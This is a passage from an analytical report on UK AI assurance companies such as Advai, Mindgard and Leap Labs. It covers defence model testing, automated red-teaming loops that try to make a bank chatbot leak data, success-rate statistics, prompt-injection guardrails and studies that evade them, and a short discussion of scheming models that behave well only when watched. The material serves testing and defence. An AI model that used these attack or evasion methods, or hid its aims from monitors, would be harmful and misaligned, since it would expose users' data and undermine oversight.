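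Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, and partly because a small change is easy to define for an image but not for text. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can leave the meaning intact. A verifier would need a mathematical description of all the harmless rewordings, which nobody has. Steven Willmott, the company's chief executive, writes in *Spec27* that the models and the range of possible inputs are massive, and that testers often have no access to the model itself.

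Amadeus Capital Partners, an investor in Safe Intelligence, expected some of the company's techniques to apply to language models later. Safe Intelligence meanwhile took a different approach with Spec27, introduced in 2026, which lets customers write down how an AI agent should behave and generate tests from that description. The software interacts with the agent as a user would, without seeing the model or its code. Willmott (2026) argued in the talk *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet* that such descriptions stay useful when a customer changes the underlying model.

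That is probably a sensible product, but it offers tests rather than the proofs the older one could offer. The drift view predicts this kind of move from original research towards something easier to sell. Here, though, the technical obstacles are enough to explain the move, since no verifier can yet prove much about a large language model without access to its internals.

### The AI Model Arena

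Advai's most visible defence contract is for a platform that helps the MOD choose between other companies' AI models. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced the platform, where suppliers submit models for the MOD to compare, in November 2025. Advai built it with the Defence AI Centre and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund for security technology. The platform followed a project with the Royal Navy in which the MOD independently tested models from several suppliers side by side for the first time.

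Experts usually review proposals one at a time. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), written on Advai's behalf, explains that this is slow and leaves officials comparing polished demonstrations. In the Arena, Advai and the customer first design tests around a task, such as spotting objects or retrieving information. Suppliers then submit trained models through the same software connection, and every model goes through identical tests. Officials see the results on a dashboard with live rankings, and suppliers receive feedback.

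The Defence AI Centre names four categories of test. Fawcett defines the last three, and the examples here are for a vehicle detector.

| Category | What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does the task | Share of vehicles found in clear footage |
| Reliability | Consistency in normal conditions | Similar results from one ordinary flight to the next |
| Robustness | Consistency in unusual conditions | Results in fog, glare or heavy camera noise |
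| Security | Consistency under attack | Results when somebody is trying to deceive the model |

The platform can assess up to 100 models at once, and up to 100 suppliers can enter a selection process that eliminates some at each stage. Fawcett claims the platform lets a customer evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but does not publish the comparison behind these figures.

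The tests draw on requirements such as JSP 936, the MOD's policy on dependable AI. Officials told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 had given discussions of assurance a common reference point but needed more detail. A policy can require a system to be robust without stating, for example, how many vehicles it may miss in fog of a given thickness. The designer of an Arena test has to supply such numbers, so part of Advai's job is to turn written rules into measurable criteria. The resulting scores can also serve as evidence of compliance.

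The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One example of its use since then is a competition that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) opened in September. The MOD's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers of computer vision for autonomous land drones that operate in a swarm. The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID), which the MOD announced in June 2026 to bring AI into military use faster. TF RAID measures its success by operational advantage, so the Arena is part of the effort to get AI into service.

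The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The second, in which suppliers work with military users and more realistic data, was due to run from 14 to 30 October. Evaluation was to follow, with a third stage in early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a procurement website, puts the competition's value at £2.5 million. By early December 2026 neither the MOD nor Advai appeared to have published any results from the Arena, for this competition or earlier use, so it is too soon to know whether models that rank highly there do better in the field.

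Karner and colleagues point out that this kind of competition cannot easily test AI that is part of a larger platform or a system of systems. In a drone swarm, for example, a vision model that performs well alone may pass its mistakes on to other drones. The second stage should help because it uses feedback from live exercises.

Hogan Lovells adds that no test before deployment can establish how people will use a system later. The firm imagines a tool that a defence organisation buys to help analysts sort sensor data. Over time, a contractor connects it to another system, and its output contributes to a decision about where to send a drone. Even a thorough original test might not have covered that use.

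### What is new, what is known and what stays secret

Most of the robustness testing Advai describes publicly uses established methods. Researchers published ways to find adversarial examples for image models more than a decade ago, and adding fog to a photograph takes only basic software. Advai contributes a large library of tests, software to run them automatically, staff with security clearance, and experience of what matters to a particular customer. A ministry short of skilled people may find this worth paying for. Under this report's classification, the work is applied testing and security, with some compliance work where the tests follow JSP 936.

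The work for DASA and Dstl is the best evidence that defence customers also pay for new methods. The UK government says the second phase aimed for a significant advance in adversarial patterns, but its case study gives no measurements of the results. The Arena is a new way of buying AI, though its tests seem to use familiar techniques. Safe Intelligence's research on rotation and scale is more clearly new in technical terms, but a university and investors funded its development more than defence did.

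ARI, an American AI policy group, noted in 2026 that researchers had still not produced defences that reliably withstand adversarial attacks. Such a defence would be valuable to both drone makers and frontier developers, so a company that found one would provide a strong example for the reliability view's claim that methods carry over.

Secrecy makes such an example hard to find in defence work. The MOD has good reason to hide the conditions in which a drone misses vehicles and the details of adversarial patterns, because an enemy could use either to hide vehicles from drones. Advai and its customers may know a great deal about how vision systems fail, but other researchers have to rediscover it, so such work does not count as frontier safety research.

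Some of the barriers are commercial. Karner and colleagues report that suppliers often have little access to training data or to details of how the military will use a system. A start-up may also be unable to accept a contract that denies it the rights to a tool it develops. Short contracts give it little reason to invest in a method that will take years to pay off, since the customer may not continue after a pilot. More money may be coming, but much of the MOD's funding for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a contributed article for techUK, argues that Britain's heavy spending on its own AI still leaves a gap in independent verification.

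Some of the work in this sector is public. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has released Bailo, its software for storing models and the documents that describe them, for anyone to use. But a record-keeping tool is much easier to release than a new attack because it reveals little.

Participants in a public-sector focus group told Karner and colleagues that assurance companies concentrate on frontier AI, while customers need to assure a much wider range of systems. Defence demand of this kind draws testers towards object detectors and away from frontier models. Advai's 2023 agreement with the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to study advanced AI, instead drew the company towards frontier models.

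## Mindgard and the university spin-outs that sell AI red-teaming

Defence contracts gave Advai money and a reason to develop new methods. Mindgard can draw new methods from the university laboratory it came from. University researchers have to produce original work whether or not customers want it, so the link might keep the company doing research as its sales grow. How far this supports the funding view depends on who pays the researchers.

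### From a Lancaster laboratory to Boston

Peter Garraghan, a professor of computer science at Lancaster University, leads a laboratory there that studies AI security. Mindgard began as a spin-out in 2022, according to Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd*. Garraghan was at first both chief executive and chief technology officer. The other founders were Neeraj Suri, also a Lancaster researcher, and Steve Street, who ran sales and operations. In 2023 the university announced that intelligence organisations were already using Mindgard's software and that the company would now sell it to businesses.

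Mindgard planned to use its next investment to enter North America and speed up its research and development, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*. It had already appointed heads of product and marketing to lead the American expansion. In October 2025 the company opened a US headquarters in Boston. It also appointed James Brear, who had previously run a security automation company, as its new chief executive and made Garraghan chief science officer, with more time for long-term research (Mindgard, 2025).

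Mindgard raised a further $30 million in August 2026. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* lists product engineering, sales and marketing as the planned uses of the money, but not research. The drift view predicts this change, but a company with a working product and more customers would hire salespeople under any of the three views.

Mindgard's customers are in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming, digital services, semiconductors and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026). Companies in these industries mostly use AI and seldom build frontier models.

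### Who owns the students' results

TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that the results of doctoral students at Lancaster pass to Mindgard. The terms do not appear to be public, but the university's general rules show how such a transfer could work.

Under Lancaster University's *IP Policy* (2019), the university owns the intellectual property (IP) its employees create in their jobs. Students own theirs by default, but the university can require them to hand it over in some cases, such as when it pays the student a stipend, the work builds on IP that staff created, or an outside sponsor has a right to the IP. The university then decides who will own the IP, following any agreements it has with other organisations. A student on a stipend who writes a program to detect hostile prompts might therefore have to assign it to the university, which could pass it to a company.

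Under the same rules, the university may delay a paper while it applies for a patent, but it may not suppress the results. Authors also keep the copyright in their papers and theses. One company can therefore have the sole right to sell the software from a doctoral project, even though anyone can use the paper.

People also move between the two organisations. The SEAL Lab, Garraghan's group, lists two current doctoral students, Lewis Birch and William Hackett, who are also founding engineers at Mindgard. An undated advertisement in Lancaster University's *PhD opportunities* offers a place in the group, fully funded for three and a half years, and includes jobs at Mindgard among the benefits. Its suggested topics include finding AI systems hidden within an organisation and detecting attacks while a system is running, and Mindgard sells products for both.

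The advertisement does not name the studentship's funder, but it credits the laboratory with over £14 million in external grants. Garraghan continued to win grants after founding the company. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* names Garraghan, then also Mindgard's chief executive, as the lead researcher for Lancaster's part of that project.

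Doctoral students must do original research to earn their degrees, so Mindgard will have new research to use as long as it can draw on these students, even if its customers would be happy with old methods. But if grants pay for the students, their research is better evidence of what public money can do than of what the market pays for.

### How automated red-teaming works

In automated red-teaming, software carries out the attacks. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal one customer's balance to another. The tester creates a fictional customer with a balance of £4,172.16 and starts a loop:

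1. An attacker, which may be a language model or a library of stored inputs, proposes an input.
2. The target, in this case the chatbot, answers.
3. A judge scores the answer. If it contains £4,172.16, the attempt has succeeded.
4. The attacker uses the score to choose the next input, and the loop repeats until it reaches a set number of attempts.

The fictional balance makes judging easy, because no honest answer would contain it. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot gave investment advice that the bank forbids. A person or a second language model has to read each answer, and may score it out of ten. Partial scores help the attacker, because a rise from two to five suggests that the attack is closer to succeeding, while a series of plain failures gives little guidance.

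*garak* (2024), an open-source testing tool, has a similar structure. Its "probes" send inputs to a "generator", its term for any language model or dialogue system under test, so testers can use the same probes on many products. Some newer systems also train the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

Mindgard's product tests a running system without reading its code. It can try hundreds of attack scenarios and repeat them whenever the customer changes the model or the software around it. It sorts its findings into the categories of MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, two public catalogues of security threats. The customer's engineers can use the findings to fix faults, and its compliance staff can keep them as a record in a format that auditors recognise.

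### What a success rate means

Suppose 15 of 500 attempts on the bank's chatbot succeed, a success rate of 3%. That may sound low, but attackers can try again. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 100 attempts, 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the probability of at least one success is about 95%.

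| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success at a 3% rate | At a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 78% | 39% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The bottom right of the table also shows that if the true success rate is 1%, 300 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 failures therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it would take about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

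Rates of this size occur in practice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 frontier AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions for a user. Participants made 1.8 million attempts in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts (about 3.3%) made an agent break its rules.

Judges' mistakes can distort these figures badly. If t is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate r will on average be:

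r = st + f(1 − t)

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge counts every real success but also counts 2% of failures as successes. In 500 attempts it will count the 5 real successes and about 10 false ones, so the reported rate will be 3%, as in the bank's test. The true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%, not the 95% implied by a 3% rate. A judge can also miss real successes. If it misses half of them, a result of no successes in 300 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, instead of 1%.

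Checking a sample of answers by hand helps, but the sample has to include apparent failures. Checking only the reported successes will remove the false ones but won't find successes the judge missed.

The attempts are rarely independent either, because the loop bases each one on the last. If the first 400 attempts produce 3 successes and the final 100 produce 12, the average is still 3%, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is, because the attacker succeeded in 12% of the final 100 attempts.

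Dependence can also make the chatbot look less safe. Suppose the 500 attempts are 50 variations on each of ten ideas, and all 15 successes come from one idea. An attacker using any of the other nine could fail 100 times in a row. Testing ten ideas this way provides much less information than 500 independent attempts would. Similarly, 300 failures from ten ideas are weak evidence about an eleventh.

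So a success rate applies only to a particular attacker, judge and number of attempts. A customer comparing two red-teaming companies, or this year's chatbot with last year's, has to keep all three the same.

### Finding unlisted systems and protecting running ones

A red team can test only the systems it knows about. Staff may paste customer records into a chatbot that their employer never approved, or a department may connect an AI agent to its email without telling the security team. The industry calls this shadow AI. Software can look for it by comparing the organisation's official list of AI systems with records such as network traffic to AI providers, installed programs and new connections between accounts. Anything in those records but not on the list needs investigating.

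Since March 2026, Mindgard has also sold a tool that examines a system the customer already knows about. According to Mindgard (2026), it identifies the system's safeguards, standing instructions, and the tools and outside services the system can use. A tester can then concentrate on the connections that could do the most harm. For the bank, a chatbot that can move money deserves more attention than one that only answers questions about opening hours.

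Run-time protection works while people are using the system. It is usually a guardrail, software that checks each input or output and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. A guardrail might check for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to bypass a model's safeguards, or for prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in material the model will process.

Guardrails can fail badly on material unlike what they are usually tested on. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports tests of eleven prompt-injection guardrails on legal contracts and concludes that none was usable for this purpose. Some flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and none was better on every measure than a simple search for suspicious wording.

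In June 2026 Mindgard launched GuardBuster, which tests other suppliers' guardrails. Salivio (2026) points out in *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* that buyers often have only the accuracy figures a supplier publishes. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Salivio that the industry needs independent validation of guardrails. That is a fair point, which the contract study supports. But Mindgard also sells run-time protection, so it may have to assess a rival's product, and a buyer would have reason to ask for its test methods as well as its scores.

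### What Mindgard's researchers have published

The group's most recent defensive paper, *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), describes a guardrail that needs no training. The guardrail uses activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a text.

The software first runs 50 safe and 50 unsafe example prompts through an existing model and stores the activations from several of the model's layers. When a new prompt arrives, the software finds the examples whose activations are most similar to the new prompt's. The risk score is the share of these "nearest neighbours" that are unsafe, with closer ones given more weight. For example, if ten of 13 equally close neighbours are unsafe, the score is 10/13, or 0.77. A separate, smaller model compares the meaning of the texts and produces a second score. If one score has clearly higher confidence, the software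 uses it. Otherwise, it blends the two.

A customer can change what the guardrail blocks by changing the examples. Processing the 100 examples took about eight seconds. Processing a set of 13,854 prompts took about seven minutes, compared with seven hours to retrain the same model on them, according to *kNNGuard* (2026), Mindgard's summary of the paper.

The researchers tested the guardrail in six domains and measured its F1 score, which is high only if a guardrail catches most of the bad prompts and most of the prompts it blocks really are bad. Its average of 87.4% was the highest of the guardrails they compared. It scored between 95% and 99% in the three domains that involve code and medicine, where the task was largely to recognise off-topic prompts. If the 87.4% is a simple average, it averaged only about 77% in the three domains that concern security teams most (general safety, jailbreaks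 and prompt injection). Mindgard also cautions that the results are not fully comparable because it tested the other guardrails only in the domains relevant to each.

The share of harmless prompts the guardrail blocked and the share of bad prompts it missed add up to 26.3%. For example, it could have blocked 6% of harmless prompts and missed 20.3% of bad ones. At those rates, on a service that receives 10,000 prompts a day, ten of them attacks, it would stop about eight attacks and block about 600 harmless prompts. Few businesses would accept blocking that many harmless prompts, so a customer would probably make the guardrail less strict and let more attacks through.

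The method was public, so an outsider could check it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it on longer texts using two small open models. The test measured how often the guardrail gave a random bad text a higher risk score than a random good one. A perfect guardrail scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detecting harmful content | Short texts | Long texts |
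|---|---|---|
| Activation score alone | 0.742 | 0.554 |
| Both scores combined | 0.778 | 0.721 |
| Both scores combined, with long examples for long texts | 0.778 | 0.886 |

"Short" here means up to 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and "long" means more than 1,000. Activations change as a text gets longer, so those of a long text differ from those of the short examples whether or not the text is harmful. Ronchetti largely solved this by giving the software a second set of longer examples. This helped much less with a harder task, checking whether an answer agrees with a long source document. The activation score on that task fell from 0.994 on short texts to 0.556 on long ones, and the longer examples raised it only to 0.607.

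Ronchetti's audit, published four months after the original paper, identified a serious weakness and offered a partial repair. An outsider could not have done this if Mindgard had kept the method secret. *kNNGuard* meets two of the three conditions for frontier safety research, since it is new and others can use it. It does not meet the third, because its tests concern off-topic requests and ordinary misuse, not severe harm from frontier models.

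The paper is weaker evidence that sales pay for research. It appeared four years after Mindgard was founded, which fits that view. But the SEAL Lab lists Mahmoud Abdelfattah as a first-year doctoral student and Hamid Nasiri as a postdoctoral researcher, and gives neither a role at Mindgard. Only Garraghan belongs to both organisations.

The group also researches the theft of AI models. Mindgard's *Discover what your AI can do before an attacker does* lists a study that copied part of a ChatGPT-class model's ability into a smaller model for about $50. A defensive study found that changing how software carries out a model's calculations could make one kind of theft up to 43% less successful. Another listed study found that attackers could evade six popular guardrails, in some cases every time. The theft research has continued since the company moved towards the United States, and a conference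 accepted another paper on it for July 2026, according to Mindgard's *EAI SecureComm 2026*.

Mindgard's staff also look for security flaws in widely used products, including ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and report what they find to the makers. By March 2026 the company counted more than 80 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 90 days, and by August it put the total at more than 150. These counts are Mindgard's own, but John Swanson, head of security at the company that makes the Zed code editor, confirmed that Mindgard's reports had led to fixes there.

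These reports protect many people who never paid Mindgard, and the company has a commercial reason to produce them, because finding a fault in a famous product attracts attention and shows customers what its testers can do. For the same reason, Mindgard has more incentive to look for faults that are easy to demonstrate in well-known products than to spend years on a problem that may have no striking result.

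### Trismik and three London security companies

Trismik, in Cambridge, also grew out of university research, but it sells model evaluation rather than red-teaming. Evaluation measures how well a system usually performs, while red-teaming looks for the worst thing it can do. A law firm might use an evaluation to check whether a cheaper model summarises contracts as well as its current one.

Trismik uses adaptive testing, in which the software chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. In the simplest statistical theory of such tests, a question yields p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question the model gets right half the time yields 0.25, about 25 times as much as the 0.0099 from one it gets right 99% of the time. Skipping questions that are much too easy or too hard therefore lets the tester estimate a model's ability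 with far fewer questions. Adaptive testing is less useful for finding rare dangers, because a model with a high average score may still do something terrible once in 10,000 attempts.

Three London companies sell security products that complement or compete with Mindgard's. Two of them, Geordie AI and Secure Agentics, guard AI agents. If an insurer's agent reads emails about claims and can pay refunds, for example, a product that guards it needs to identify which accounts and tools the agent can use, monitor what it does with them, and block any payment that breaks the insurer's rules. This overlaps with shadow AI discovery and run-time protection, but focuses more on actions than on the text of a prompt.

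RevEng.AI uses AI to examine compiled software, the form in which companies usually sell programs. Its analysis can help a buyer that has no source code to read, such as a hospital, look for hidden malicious functions. The program may have nothing to do with AI, so RevEng.AI is mostly an ordinary security company. Its work counts as AI assurance only when the software it examines is part of an AI system.

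| Company | What the customer wants to check | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | AI models, agents and applications | A chatbot reveals another customer's data |
| Trismik | Models that the customer may use | A cheaper model makes more mistakes in the customer's field |
| Geordie AI and Secure Agentics | Agents at work | An agent pays the wrong person |
| RevEng.AI | Compiled software | A program contains hidden malicious code |

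### Where data theft meets frontier risks

A company can lose money or customers, or be fined, because of the faults in that table. Frontier safety research concerns much larger harms, which most of these companies' customers think others should deal with.

The two kinds of work overlap and often involve the same models, since a business may build its agent on a frontier model. The 2025 competition tested frontier agents for unauthorised access to data and improper financial transactions, both harms that ordinary companies face. A weakness that lets an attacker control an insurer's agent may also be present when the same model has access to a laboratory or a power grid. Gray Swan, an American company that red-teams models for AI developers, does work closer to this overlap than Mindgard's known customers require.

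Model theft is another concern for both commercial and frontier models. Someone who steals a customer-service model has taken a company's property, but someone who steals a complete frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it for anything. The $50 study copied only the ability to do a particular task, which is far less than a complete model, but defences against theft could be useful in both cases.

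Agent security may be the most important overlap, and it fits the Apollo writer's argument that methods transfer between problems. Software that stops an agent from copying confidential files to an outside server works the same way whether a criminal planted the instruction or the agent has an aim of its own.

The approach is less reliable if the agent detects that software is monitoring it. A criminal's hidden instruction can make an agent do something obviously wrong, but a scheming model could choose actions that look normal and wait for a chance to do more. Ordinary red-teaming does not measure this, because the attack comes from outside the target and the target is not trying to deceive the judge. To test for scheming, researchers need targets that behave well only when observed and judges that can distinguish them from targets that always behave well, and a bank has little reason to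 pay for either.

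## Leap Labs and the attempt to sell interpretability

A red team can show that a model fails without showing why, and it can miss faults that its attacks don't trigger. An explanation of what the model has learned might help with both problems. Leap Labs set out in 2023 to sell such explanations, but by August 2024 it described itself as a company that uses interpretability to speed up scientific discovery.

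### Cancer slides and glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow, chief executive of Leap Laboratories, was building AI for pathology in 2019 when she started to wonder what her models had learned. According to the company, existing interpretability methods disappointed her, so she began developing her own. She found that her models had sometimes learned things she didn't know.

One example comes from her time at the University of St Andrews, where she published as Jessica Cooper. In *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning* (2022), Cooper, Um and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise cells that carry CD3, a protein that marks a kind of immune cell. Counting these cells helps doctors predict how a cancer patient will fare. A standard way to find them takes nine hours and more than $70 of chemicals per slide. The network was given only images of a DNA stain,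 which takes ten minutes and costs pennies.

The researchers trained the network on lung and colon cancer slides and tested it on kidney cancer slides. It classified 80.5% of the cells correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They then looked for the features it was using:

- Models that had only measurements of each cell's size and shape did no better than chance.
- A network trained on the same slides at half the magnification did much worse, so fine detail mattered.
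- Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted small areas inside the nucleus and not the cell's edge.

This evidence pointed to the texture of chromatin, the material that contains the cell's DNA. So Rumbelow had used interpretability to learn something about biology before she had a company.

Her best-known discovery came in January 2023, when she and Matthew Watkins were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers now called MATS. They were working on prompt generation, in which an algorithm searches for the input that makes a chosen output most likely. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. When they grouped GPT-2's tokens by their embeddings, they noticed some that made no sense, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

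Cooper and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that these "glitch tokens" caused a previously undocumented failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 might be unable to repeat the token, or might respond with an insult. Many of the tokens also made its answers to the same prompt vary, even at a setting that should always produce the same answer. This probably happened because developers built the token list from one collection of text and trained the model on another. Some strings, including Reddit usernames, were common enough in the first to become tokens but so rare in the second that the model never learned how to handle them.

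ChatGPT no longer had the problem by mid-February. The tokens were more odd than dangerous, but they showed that studying a model's internals can reveal a fault that ordinary tests would probably miss, since few testers would think to type " SolidGoldMagikarp". The discovery attracted wide interest, and Rumbelow secured funding to found Leap with Jugal Patel.

### The universal interpretability engine

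The founders wanted methods that assumed as little as possible about a model's design or the type of data it used. Leap Labs said it was building interpretability for "next year's models", which might be structured differently from current ones. A general method also lets a company sell the same tool to a hospital and a carmaker. According to the summary of a company talk in AI Tinkerers' *Leap Labs*, the methods didn't need the original training data, which a third-party tester often can't get.

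The engine's main output was a prototype, the input that a model treats as most typical of a class. For a model that classifies biopsy images, the software finds the prototype for "malignant" in four steps:

1. It runs a blank image through the model and records the score for "malignant".
2. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect that score.
3. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.
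4. It repeats the process, by default up to 1,000 times.

This is much like the search for an adversarial example, but without a limit on the size of the change. The small model from the discussion of Advai multiplies three numbers by 2, −1 and 1 and outputs "vehicle" if the total is above zero. If each number must be between 0 and 1, the prototype for "vehicle" is (1, 0, 1), which scores 3. It shows that high first and third numbers count in favour of a vehicle and a high second number counts against.

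Leap Labs explained in the engine's documentation that a prototype can expose a shortcut like the scanner mark on the chest X-rays. The prototype for "malignant" might contain a laboratory's markings instead of abnormal cells.

The engine also measured "entanglement", the extent to which two classes share features. *ML Interpretability*, a video tutorial that Leap sponsored, explains that in a food classifier, ice cream and frozen yogurt should share features, but if cheesecake and dogs do, the model is probably using the wrong ones and may confuse the two. A third function, feature isolation, highlighted the parts of an image that led to a prediction.

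As with adversarial examples, an unrestricted search for a prototype can produce an image that scores very highly but looks like noise to a person. Leap's software therefore penalised fine patterns and randomly shifted or distorted the image during the search. These measures make a prototype easier to read, but they also change the image, so a clear picture may partly reflect the software's settings.

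The founders had wanted a theoretical reason for every setting and warned against adjusting a method until its results look sensible to people. But the documentation told users to experiment with the penalty on fine patterns because the right value was hard to predict. It compared this to focusing binoculars.

The engine was also far from universal. Socket's listing of *leap-ie* version 0.3.2, from late 2024, still gives image classifiers as the only supported models. Users had to load the model into the software, which outsiders can't do with a closed model such as GPT-4. Frontier developers could have loaded their own models, but their main products were language models, which the engine didn't support.

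Explanations are also hard to sell because customers usually have no correct explanation to check them against, whereas they can compare two vehicle detectors by counting the vehicles each one misses. Rumbelow had written about this in a post on "the ground truth problem" in evaluating interpretability methods.

### PIZZA and the four-word prompt

Leap's next tool did work on closed language models. In *PIZZA*, Rumbelow (2024) announced a free, open-source library for attribution, which measures how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The same post, republished as Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, explains that a chatbot's own account of an output might not reflect what caused it, because the account is new text written in response to a new question.

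PIZZA instead changes the prompt and records how the output changes. In an invented example, a model answers "Name France's capital city" with "Paris" and gives that answer a probability of 0.90. The tester then removes one word at a time from the prompt.

| Word removed | Remaining prompt | Probability of "Paris" | Word's score (fall from 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | France's capital city | 0.85 | 0.05 |
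| France's | Name capital city | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| capital | Name France's city | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| city | Name France's capital | 0.88 | 0.02 |

"France's" matters most and "city" barely matters. PIZZA can also replace a word instead of removing it, or measure how much the meaning of the answer changes, which doesn't require probabilities.

In Rumbelow's own example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John comes in, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. GPT-3.5 got it wrong. "Apple" scored 0.36 and the three words "in 1 word" scored between 0.26 and 0.31 each, while the three tokens that make up "pencils" scored only 0.09 each. When Rumbelow changed the instruction about length, the answer improved. The scores did suggest something to try, but a single better answer is weak evidence that they had identified the cause of the error.

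Removing words one at a time takes about one model run per word. PIZZA can save time with hierarchical perturbation, the method Rumbelow had used on the cell images. This method removes large chunks first, then splits only those that matter into smaller ones. If only one word in a 64-word prompt matters, halving the text six times and testing both halves each time takes 12 runs instead of 64. The real method uses overlapping chunks, so it needs more runs than this. If most of the words matter, it can be slower than testing them one by one.

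Both methods can miss the joint effect of words that work together. In the table, "capital" and "city" have a combined score of 0.32. But if removing both, which leaves "Name France's", lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.05, the pair's real effect is 0.85. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduced hierarchical perturbation, acknowledges this limitation for separate features whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects. Every combination of four words can be tested because there are only 15, but a 20-word prompt has more than a million.

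Rumbelow hoped PIZZA would have safety uses. A model that is lying, making something up or hiding a coded message might rely on its prompt in an unusual way, which a monitor could detect. These uses would have made PIZZA relevant to frontier safety research, but Rumbelow presented them as ideas for other people to test and offered no results. Leap also let anyone use the code for free, so PIZZA is poor evidence of a market for explanations.

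### From explaining models to explaining data

By 2025, Leap's main product was the Discovery Engine, which trains a model on a scientist's data and then explains the model so that the scientist can learn about the data. Leap's 2023 engine explained models so that their owners could judge them.

*Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all worked at Leap, describes how the software works. It first cleans the data, then trains several kinds of model and chooses the best one, using data held out from training to check that the model has not merely memorised its examples. Next it extracts patterns, which are sets of conditions that change what to expect of the target, such as a high reading on one blood test combined with a middling reading on another. Finally, it produces a report that separates "discoveries", which the data strongly support,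 from "hypotheses", which go beyond the data and need further research.

Leap Labs' system doesn't start from pre-trained models, because patterns learned from other data could contaminate the results. A language model compares the findings with published research only after the software has tested them. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the company's description of the system, claims that the system needs only hundreds of samples and is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis.

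Foxabbott and colleagues compared the software with the best models from five published papers. R² is the share of a target's variation that a model accounts for, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Dataset | Measure | Published model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C diagnosis | Accuracy | 91.5% | 97.7% |
| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, 4 targets | Average R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
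| Ozone levels, 15 targets | Average R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 89.1% | 89.3% |

The Discovery Engine did better on all five averages and on 19 of the 22 separate targets. It did slightly worse at predicting support for climate policy and willingness to share climate information, and clearly worse on one ozone measure. The ozone comparison was fairly easy because the original researchers had published their models as baselines for others to improve on. In the hearing study, the Discovery Engine was slightly more accurate but worse at ranking people by risk.

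The result for predicting concrete strength looks too good. The published error is 3.26 megapascals, while Foxabbott and colleagues report an error of 0.28 without a unit. If theirs is also in megapascals, it is smaller than the usual difference in strength between two samples of the same concrete. The software may have rescaled the strengths before training and measured its error on the new scale, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

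The explanations for concrete are puzzling too. The original paper named age among the most important features, as expected for a material that hardens over time, but age is not among the Discovery Engine's top three. Foxabbott and colleagues say differences are unsurprising because their model is better and has learned other patterns. That may be true, but if the performance figure is wrong, it is not a reason to prefer the new explanation.

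The benchmark mostly measures prediction, whereas Leap's main selling point is discovery. The best example of a discovery comes from the hepatitis data. On their own, readings of 50 to 66 for ALP, a liver enzyme, were associated with a lower risk of hepatitis C, but they were associated with a much higher risk in people whose readings for another enzyme, AST, were in the top fifth. Adding the two enzymes' separate effects would miss this. Doctors would need to see the pattern in other patients before relying on it. Some other patterns were already known, such as the link between lead in the blood and hearing loss.

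### Checking a pattern

Software that tests thousands of patterns will find some that are due only to chance. Suppose it tests 1,000, of which 50 are real, and accepts any that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if it finds all 50 real ones, it will also accept about 48 of the 950 false ones, so nearly half its discoveries will be wrong. After Rumbelow wrote about Leap's approach in a May 2025 post, *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, a reader asked how the company dealt with this problem.

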